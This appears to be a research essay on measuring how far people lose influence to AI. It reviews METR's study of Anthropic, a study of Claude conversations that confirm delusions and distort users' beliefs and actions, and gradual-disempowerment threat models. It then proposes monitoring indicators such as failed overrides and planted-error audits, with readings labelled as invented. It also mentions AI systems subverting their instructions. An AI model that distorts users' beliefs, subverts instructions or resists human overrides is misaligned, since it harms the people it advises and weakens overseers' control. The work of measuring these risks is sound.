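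METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR later spent eleven weeks studying the company, with access to internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In informal Slack polls, some employees had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. A person's working speed and a company's rate of progress are different quantities, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on polls.

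METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, which fits the large share of work at AL3. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of measures that other companies could also report, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

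### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

The index of AI research covers work, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers personal use. It analyses 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. By its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

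They then separated the potential for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. The potential exists when Claude confirms a delusion, or when a user asks it to judge what is right or to script a message to a partner. Actual disempowerment occurs when the user acts on the delusion or regrets sending the message. This distinction resembles the one between vulnerability and stress, and it makes the study unusual among attempts to measure human influence.

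| | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe potential to distort beliefs** | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| **Distorted beliefs, detected** | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| **Distorted actions, detected** | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgements. The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to return to the conversation and say so.

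The rate varies widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. If programmers came to use Claude more while everyone else used it as before, the overall rate would fall even though nobody was better off.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used conversations on which users had sent feedback from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why, but the people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

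A further weakness is that AI models did the rating. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. Two of the study's four authors worked for Anthropic when it appeared, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

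The study measures individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole systems. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' output reflects human values less well, then important work will drift away from those values before AI replaces anyone. This is plausible, but a week of private conversations can't test it.

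### Why adoption is not disempowerment

Several of these measures count how much people use AI, but using it can increase a person's influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people would not necessarily be disempowered if everyone had AI write all their code, and that many would welcome the help. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

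Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite positioning. They treat deference the same way, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. The important question is whether people still understand their situation and get outcomes they would endorse.

AI adoption figures are a reasonable measure of how vulnerable people are to losing influence, but a poor measure of how much they have already lost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence when others no longer need their work, which can happen even while they are delighted with the tools. A programmer who uses AI to produce ten times as much code has more influence over software, but perhaps less bargaining power with an employer.

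*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests pairing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. For example, an October 2026 Anthropic study of its own workforce combined usage data with staff records, surveys and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian press report.

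In the usage data, AI agents' working hours overtook those of employees in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. People were still making the decisions, and employees described checking and coordination as the main limits on using more agents. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced would have taken more than half the working week. This shortage of human attention is also a sign of vulnerability, because it gives companies a reason to rely on people less.

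Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The study doesn't claim that AI caused this. But if the decline continued, fewer people would learn the work well enough to take it back from AI, a problem that Moon and Boudreaux's test of reversibility is meant to detect.

Interviews also have limits, because people may not notice a loss of influence or may enjoy it. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than usual. A direct test avoids this problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending people who approve AI decisions some examples they ought to reject. Suppose two reviewers each approve 98 per cent of ordinary cases, but when an auditor plants 20 bad decisions among them, one reviewer catches 18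 and the other catches 4. The second is mostly rubber-stamping. A reply to the post adds that oversight can fail even when reviewers spot the fault, for example because an institution fears liability or responds too slowly.

The table sets out the type, frequency and history of each measure.

| Measure | Type | What it captures | Frequency | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracking AI Influence* | Dashboard | Mostly vulnerability | No stated schedule | Not stated |
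| Membership of decisive coalitions (Moon and Boudreaux) | Set of metrics | Loss of formal power | Not yet collected | None |
| Test of reversibility (Moon and Boudreaux) | Benchmark | Vulnerability | Not yet collected | None |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Composite index with separate profiles | Power between human groups | Regular updates planned | None |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Rating of tasks at one company | Vulnerability | Regular publication planned | From August 2025 |
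| Anthropic's workforce study | Usage data with surveys and interviews | Mostly vulnerability | One study | January 2025 to August 2026 |
| Potential disempowerment (Sharma and colleagues) | Rates in conversations | Vulnerability | One study | One week, plus a year of user feedback |
| Actual disempowerment (Sharma and colleagues) | Rates in conversations | Loss, for individuals | One study | One week |

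## Applying the division of labour to human influence

Central banks use a single index to measure stress and many separate indicators to track vulnerability. No published study has tested whether this arrangement would work for monitoring human influence. The assessment of the conditions, the calculations and the paired design below are therefore original analysis unless a source is named.

### The conditions that finance meets

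No measure of human influence has the weekly data and long history that Holló and colleagues required for the CISS, since data on AI go back only about two years.

Organisations could close part of this gap by logging every human override of an AI system on the day it happens. But finance also has prices, which reflect what investors expect. A bank's bonds lose value when people start to think it will fail, often before it misses a payment. Nobody trades a claim on human influence, so there is no price that would give a similar warning. Still, twenty annual readings would be enough to show a loss of influence that takes twenty years, so daily data isn't needed for that.

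Finance has had too few crises to calibrate its tools well, and there are no past cases of humans losing influence to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the longer version of a conference paper, recommends studying similar dynamics in earlier technological transitions. It also points to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Researchers could test whether political rights in such states weakened after taxes fell as a share of government revenue. The comparison would be imperfect, since an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and AI might replace them too.

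Financial crises also have dates, whereas Boudreaux warns in the RAND interview that there might be no clear moment when people lose their agency. Without a date, researchers can't separate the readings before the event from those in normal times, so they can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. They could instead count small events with dates, such as a failed attempt to carry out an order to stop an AI system.

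People might lose influence even while their living conditions improve. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which the economy grows, crime falls and people stay wealthy while they make a shrinking share of the decisions. Someone who judged human influence by prosperity would be wrongly reassured, as would someone who judged financial risk by a low stress index in the middle of a credit boom.

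No authority is responsible for human influence in the way that one is responsible for the countercyclical capital buffer. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could measure who belongs to decisive coalitions, alongside the reliability and security of AI systems. But the institute's guidance on AI is voluntary, and even with these measurements it couldn't order a hospital to keep enough doctors who can work without AI. A monitoring body that relied on AI to compile and interpret its indicators might also be losing the human influence it was supposed to protect.

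The last condition is a tool that still works after the damage has begun. Capital that banks built up in good years is still there when a crisis starts. The nearest equivalents for human influence are trained staff, working procedures and the legal right to overrule a system, all of which can disappear as people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues list other tools, including mandatory human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind others that don't.

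Funding and legislation could provide better data and an authority to interpret them. The absence of an outbreak and the loss of working tools are harder to fix because both are part of the hypothesis.

### What standard scales do to a steady loss

Even with good data, the usual ways of putting indicators on a common scale would fail for a slow, regular loss. Let Lₜ be the influence people have lost by quarter t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it), and let it grow by the same amount c every quarter:

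Lₜ = c × t

Every reading is the highest so far, so its rank in its own history is always 1. In a weekly index built like the CISS, every segment would then have the value 1, which is 0.5 above the fixed midpoint, so the correlations between segments would also approach 1. With the original decay factor, they would pass 0.95 within a year, whatever they were at the start. The index would rise to its maximum of 1 and stay there.

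**Distance from the average.** After n quarters the latest reading is cn, the average is c(n + 1)/2 and the standard deviation is c√((n² − 1)/12). The standardised score is therefore

c(n − 1)/2 ÷ c√((n² − 1)/12) = √(3(n − 1)/(n + 1))

The speed c cancels out. The score is 1.57 after 10 quarters and 1.69 after 40, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73.

Mei, Phillips and Shi (2022), in *The boosted HP filter is more general than you might think*, write the Hodrick-Prescott filter's penalty in terms of the trend's second difference, the change in its slope, which is zero for a straight line. If the data lie on a straight line, a trend equal to the data makes both the deviation and the penalty zero, and no other trend can do better. The gap between the data and the trend is therefore zero in every quarter, for any positive value of the smoothing parameter.

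Here are the readings for two imaginary societies after ten years, one losing 0.25 points a quarter and the other 1 point:

| | Slow loss | Fast loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence lost** | 10 | 40 |
| **Rank** | 1 | 1 |
| **Standardised score** | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| **Gap from trend** | 0 | 0 |

One society has lost four times as much as the other, but all three measures are the same for both. An alarm based on ranks would stay on permanently, while one based on the trend gap would never sound. Real data would be noisier, so ranks would sometimes dip below 1 and the gap would fluctuate around zero, but the readings would be similar if the trend were strong compared with the noise.

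An index that recalculates its whole history, as the Kansas City Fed's does, can also make earlier losses look normal once later losses are included. The standardised score for the twentieth quarter is 1.65 when first calculated but −0.04, slightly below average, when recalculated twenty quarters later, although the people of that time had lost just as much.

### If the loss speeds up or comes all at once

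Some of these results change if the loss accelerates. If the loss grows with the square of time, the rank is still 1, but the standardised score approaches √5, or about 2.24, again regardless of the loss's size. If the loss doubles at regular intervals, the score rises without limit, though slowly.

The trend gap also becomes positive, because a filter that penalises changes in slope lags behind a curve. With the ESRB's smoothing parameter and a long history, the gap settles at about 632 times the amount by which the quarterly loss increases each quarter, so an increase of 0.001 points produces a gap of about 0.63 points. The gap can therefore help detect acceleration, but it contains no information about how much people have already lost.

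A sudden loss is much easier to detect, but only for a while. In the next example, nothing changes for 40 quarters, then people lose 10 points of influence and never regain them.

| Quarters at the new level | Influence lost | Rank | Standardised score | Gap from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 6.3 | About 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 2.0 | About 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.76 | 1.0 | About −2 |

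All three measures fall even though the loss stays at 10, because the history fills up with readings at the new level. This is appropriate for a stress index, since markets that have stayed calm at a new price level are no longer under stress, but not for a measure of influence, because people who have had no say for ten years have not regained it just because time has passed.

The rank is even more misleading when influence is lost completely. If influence falls steadily to nothing over 40 quarters, the measured loss then stays at 100. Tied readings accumulate, and after another 40 quarters the rank has fallen to 0.75, which an analyst could mistake for the start of a recovery.

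### Fixed reference levels

A measure of influence therefore needs a scale with fixed endpoints. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses one that runs from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence under the chosen method of assessment. It acknowledges that any such assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single value also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. A score of 0.7 could mean that everyone has lost some influence or that three people in ten have lost all of theirs.

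Moon and Boudreaux propose to monitor how far a society is from the end state in their model, where a single coalition decides everything. That state could mark one end of such a scale. The other end could be a level from before AI spread, and the economy has at least one long series that provides one. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If it fell to 45 per cent, analysts could report a loss of 15 percentage points from a known level, whatever had happened in the meantime. Culture and the state have no equally obvious series.

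Some levels may matter more than others. In a model summarised by MIT, accurate AI advice reduces people's incentive to learn for themselves, and their learning maintains the general knowledge everyone shares. The model has a critical threshold for that shared knowledge, which can create a tipping point. If knowledge declined steadily across the threshold, neither its rank nor its distance from trend would change at that moment, so analysts would have to compare its level with the threshold.

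Nobody knows where such thresholds lie, and Kulveit and colleagues list them as an open research question. Any reference level chosen now would be provisional and need a margin of safety.

Boudreaux tells RAND that the trajectory matters most. Fixed levels are compatible with this view because they show the trajectory clearly, as long as nobody keeps adjusting the scale to the recent past.

### The case for an index of joint losses

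There is still a good argument for a single number, because losses of human influence may spread from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think that if several systems drift away from human interests "in a correlated way", people are likely to be disempowered.

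Simultaneous losses of influence are more dangerous than isolated ones because people normally use one system to repair another. Voters can tax or regulate a company that ignores its customers, and a free press can expose a government that ignores its voters. If these checks all weaken together, people have fewer ways to respond. The CISS gives extra weight to simultaneous stress for a similar reason.

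Series with a trend appear related even when they aren't. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate in England and Wales had a correlation of 0.95 between 1866 and 1911. Both were falling, but hardly anyone would think that one caused the other.

Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated thousands of pairs of independent series, each with its own upward trend. A test at the 5 per cent level should find a false link in about one pair in twenty. With 100 observations and a clear trend in both series, it found one in every pair. When they included the trend in the regression, the rate fell to about 5 per cent. If each value also depended strongly on the previous one, or the trend changed abruptly, they had to correct for that as well.

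Random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, cause the same problem even without a trend. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* reports that Granger and Newbold, in simulations, found a false link between independent random walks 76 per cent of the time.

Using ranks doesn't solve this. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) simulated 5,000 pairs of independent walks with 2,000 observations each. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 36.8 per cent of the pairs, and standard tests found a link in about 94 per cent. Longer series don't help, because the spread of the correlations stays the same. Holló and colleagues describe the correlations in the CISS as a time-varying variant of Spearman's, so an index built the same way would tend to show losses spreading between systems whether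 or not they were.

### Whether changes work better than levels

The usual remedy is to correlate changes from one period to the next instead of levels. This worked in Xie and Zhu's simulations, where the average squared rank correlation at 2,000 observations was 0.224 for levels and below 0.001 for changes. An index of joint losses should therefore start from changes.

Correlating quarterly changes, however, misses much of a slow loss of influence. If influence falls by the same amount every quarter, the changes are constant and there is nothing to correlate. With some noise added, the correlation shows only whether unusually bad quarters coincide, so two systems could both decline for thirty years with no correlation between their changes.

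Losses may also spread slowly. A company that automates this year may not change the law until three years later, and a comparison of changes in the same quarter would miss the connection. An analyst could test different delays, but three systems can influence each other in six directions, so testing eight delays for each would take 48 tests. At the 5 per cent level, about 2.4 of them would show a link by chance.

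The amount of data also limits what can be detected. With 20 quarterly changes, or five years of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Weaker correlations would probably go unnoticed for years.

Xie and Zhu describe another kind of connection that a correlation can miss altogether. In their example, the steps of one series depend on the squares of the other's steps, so a rise and a fall of the same size have the same effect. The series are dependent even though their changes are uncorrelated. Something similar could happen if any major upheaval in the economy, good or bad for workers, led governments to hand more decisions to AI.

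Even a real correlation doesn't show that losses are spreading. A better AI model could reduce human influence in companies, newspapers and ministries in the same quarter without any of them affecting the others. An index of joint losses should still rise in that case, because people would have fewer ways to respond, but blocking the links between systems would do little good because the losses had a common cause.

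Kulveit and colleagues also describe a case in which a correlation-based index could fall as the situation worsened. If AI displaces workers and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies, people can spend as much as before. But they now depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The economic indicator improves as the political one deteriorates, so their correlation becomes negative and the index gives the political loss less weight. Showing the indicators separately would reveal both changes.

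A simpler alternative doesn't use correlations. For each system, the analyst sets a fixed level that would count as a serious loss, then counts how many systems are past their levels. The count rises when losses are widespread, needs no history of past crises and doesn't fall back just because time has passed. It gives little information about how losses spread, and its usefulness depends on how well the analyst chose the levels.

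### What a late signal is worth

Central banks can still lend and release capital after a stress index registers a crisis, but a late signal of declining human influence does more harm if people are also losing the ability to respond. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual mechanisms for correcting course.

A made-up calculation shows how much difference this makes. In one version, a prompt response always saves half of the influence people still have. In the other, it saves half only if people have lost no influence yet, and the share it saves falls in proportion as they lose more.

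| Already lost when the signal arrives | Saved if the response stays effective | Saved if it weakens with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 40 | 32 |
| 50 of 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80 of 100 | 10 | 2 |

When 20 points have been lost, the late signal is worth almost the same in both versions. At 80 points, it is worth only a fifth as much if the response has weakened. So a measure of realised loss could be useful early, provided it can detect small losses.

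*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that small reductions in human control over military systems might go undetected until people have already given up authority. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting or long-running studies could detect this sooner, but only after researchers have defined disempowerment more clearly.

A signal that comes too late for one institution can still give others time to act. If a bank discovers that none of its staff can assess a loan without AI, it may need years to retrain them. Other banks that still have experienced lending staff could respond at once by keeping them. This only works if the first bank has to publish what it found, since it would have strong reasons not to.

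### Sudden losses that people can reverse

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that human influence declines steadily, which may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* raises the possibility that accidents and political reactions could interrupt AI progress. If they do, human influence may also fall suddenly and partly recover.

A measure of current losses would be valuable in such episodes. For example, a faulty update might leave officials in several agencies unable to reverse automated benefit decisions for six weeks. The failure would have a recognisable start, people would still know how to do the work, and switching the system off would restore their control. The government could see that the fault was widespread if failed overrides rose at several agencies on the same day. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack is a real example of people regaining some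 control after a sudden failure.

Some sudden losses are irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues summarise a hypothesis by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which small AI-related harms accumulate and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This would build up and break out like a financial crisis but leave no time to respond afterwards, so only measures of vulnerability would be useful.

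### A paired design

A monitoring system for all these possibilities would need both kinds of measure. The following sketch pairs four indicators of vulnerability with four of realised loss. None of them measures how much people use AI, since use alone doesn't show whether people have lost influence.

| Indicator | What it measures | Possible reader | What a bad reading could prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
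| **Vulnerability** | | | |
| Dependence | Share of essential services that would stop without AI | Regulators of each service | A second supplier or a manual backup |
| Restoration | Share of services that return decisions to people within three days in an unannounced drill | National audit office | Repeat drills and limits on further automation |
| Unaided skill | Staff who can do the work without AI, as a percentage of those needed | Regulators and training bodies | Minimum staffing and paid practice |
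| Wage revenue | Share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work | Parliament's budget committee | Stronger voter control over other revenue |
| **Realised loss** | | | |
| Failed overrides | Share of human orders to an AI system that have no effect within a set time | Regulators of each service | Suspension of the system |
| Missed errors | Share of planted bad decisions that human reviewers approve | National audit office | Smaller caseloads or different reviewers |
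| Hidden options | Share of the options rejected by AI that an independent panel would have shortlisted | National audit office | Human review of the full list |
| Dead-end appeals | Share of appeals in which nobody has the power to change an automated decision | Courts or an ombudsman | A named official with that power |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports pairing the drills with the bottom four indicators. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The indicators measure whether people have already lost control, and the drills test whether they have a realistic way to regain it.

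The vulnerability indicators should remain separate because each calls for a different response. A shortage of trained staff and dependence on one supplier may be equally serious, but hiring people solves only the shortage. For realised losses, the readers could also use the count of indicators past a fixed level. A count of three or four would suggest a common problem that no single regulator could handle, so the problem should go to a body that can act across sectors, such as the cabinet or a parliamentary committee.

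Leaving missing data out of an index can reward secrecy. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes a composite index of the risks AI poses to democracy. The index counts an indicator in a country's score only if data for that country exist, which avoids penalising countries with poor statistics. But suppose a country has risk scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5. If it stops publishing one of the high scores, the average falls to about 0.43. In a system for monitoring human influence, an organisation that stops reporting failed overrides should therefore count as past the level until it resumes.

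Organisations would also have an incentive to look good. They could rehearse the drills, avoid issuing overrides that might fail, or make appeals so difficult that few people file them. Unannounced tests by an outside body would reduce rehearsal. Publishing the number of overrides and appeals next to the failure rates would make the other two problems easier to spot.

### Invented readings over seven years

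All the figures below are invented, including the action levels, which are the fixed values at which a reader would have to respond. Every indicator worsens steadily, apart from one quarter in year 4 when a faulty update affects several services. Values are percentages unless the row is a count.

| | Action level | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 4, faulty quarter | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Above 50 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
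| Restoration | Below 75 | 92 | 81 | 81 | 70 |
| Unaided skill | Below 80 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Wage revenue | Below 40 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 46 |
| **Vulnerabilities past the level (count)** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Failed overrides | Above 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Missed errors | Above 20 | 12 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Hidden options | Above 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dead-end appeals | Above 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
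| **Losses past the level (count)** | | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Almost every reading is the worst so far, so an index based on ranks would be at or near its maximum in all four columns and couldn't rise to register the faulty quarter. With fixed levels, the loss count goes from 0 to 2 that quarter and returns to 0 when staff fix the fault. Regulators could suspend the affected systems and hand the decisions to people, which would probably work because 81 per cent of services had passed their drills.

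In year 7 the count of losses is 1, lower than in the quarter of the faulty update, but three of the four vulnerabilities have passed the levels set for them. A government that waited for more losses would see little reason to act. If the same faulty update happened in year 7, about three in ten of the affected services could not return decisions to people in time, compared with two in ten in year 4. The ESRB's growth-at-risk model includes a similar interaction between stress and vulnerability.

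The one loss past its level in year 7 is also uncertain. If auditors planted 200 bad decisions and reviewers approved 48 of them, the rate is 24 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The true rate could be below 20 per cent, so the audit office should run a larger test before it replaces any reviewers. The shortage of people who can work without AI is less uncertain and takes longer to fix, so regulators should start training more of them immediately. It might be even better to require a minimum reserve of such staff from year 1, before any indicator looks bad, as many European authorities now keep a capital buffer above zero in normal times.
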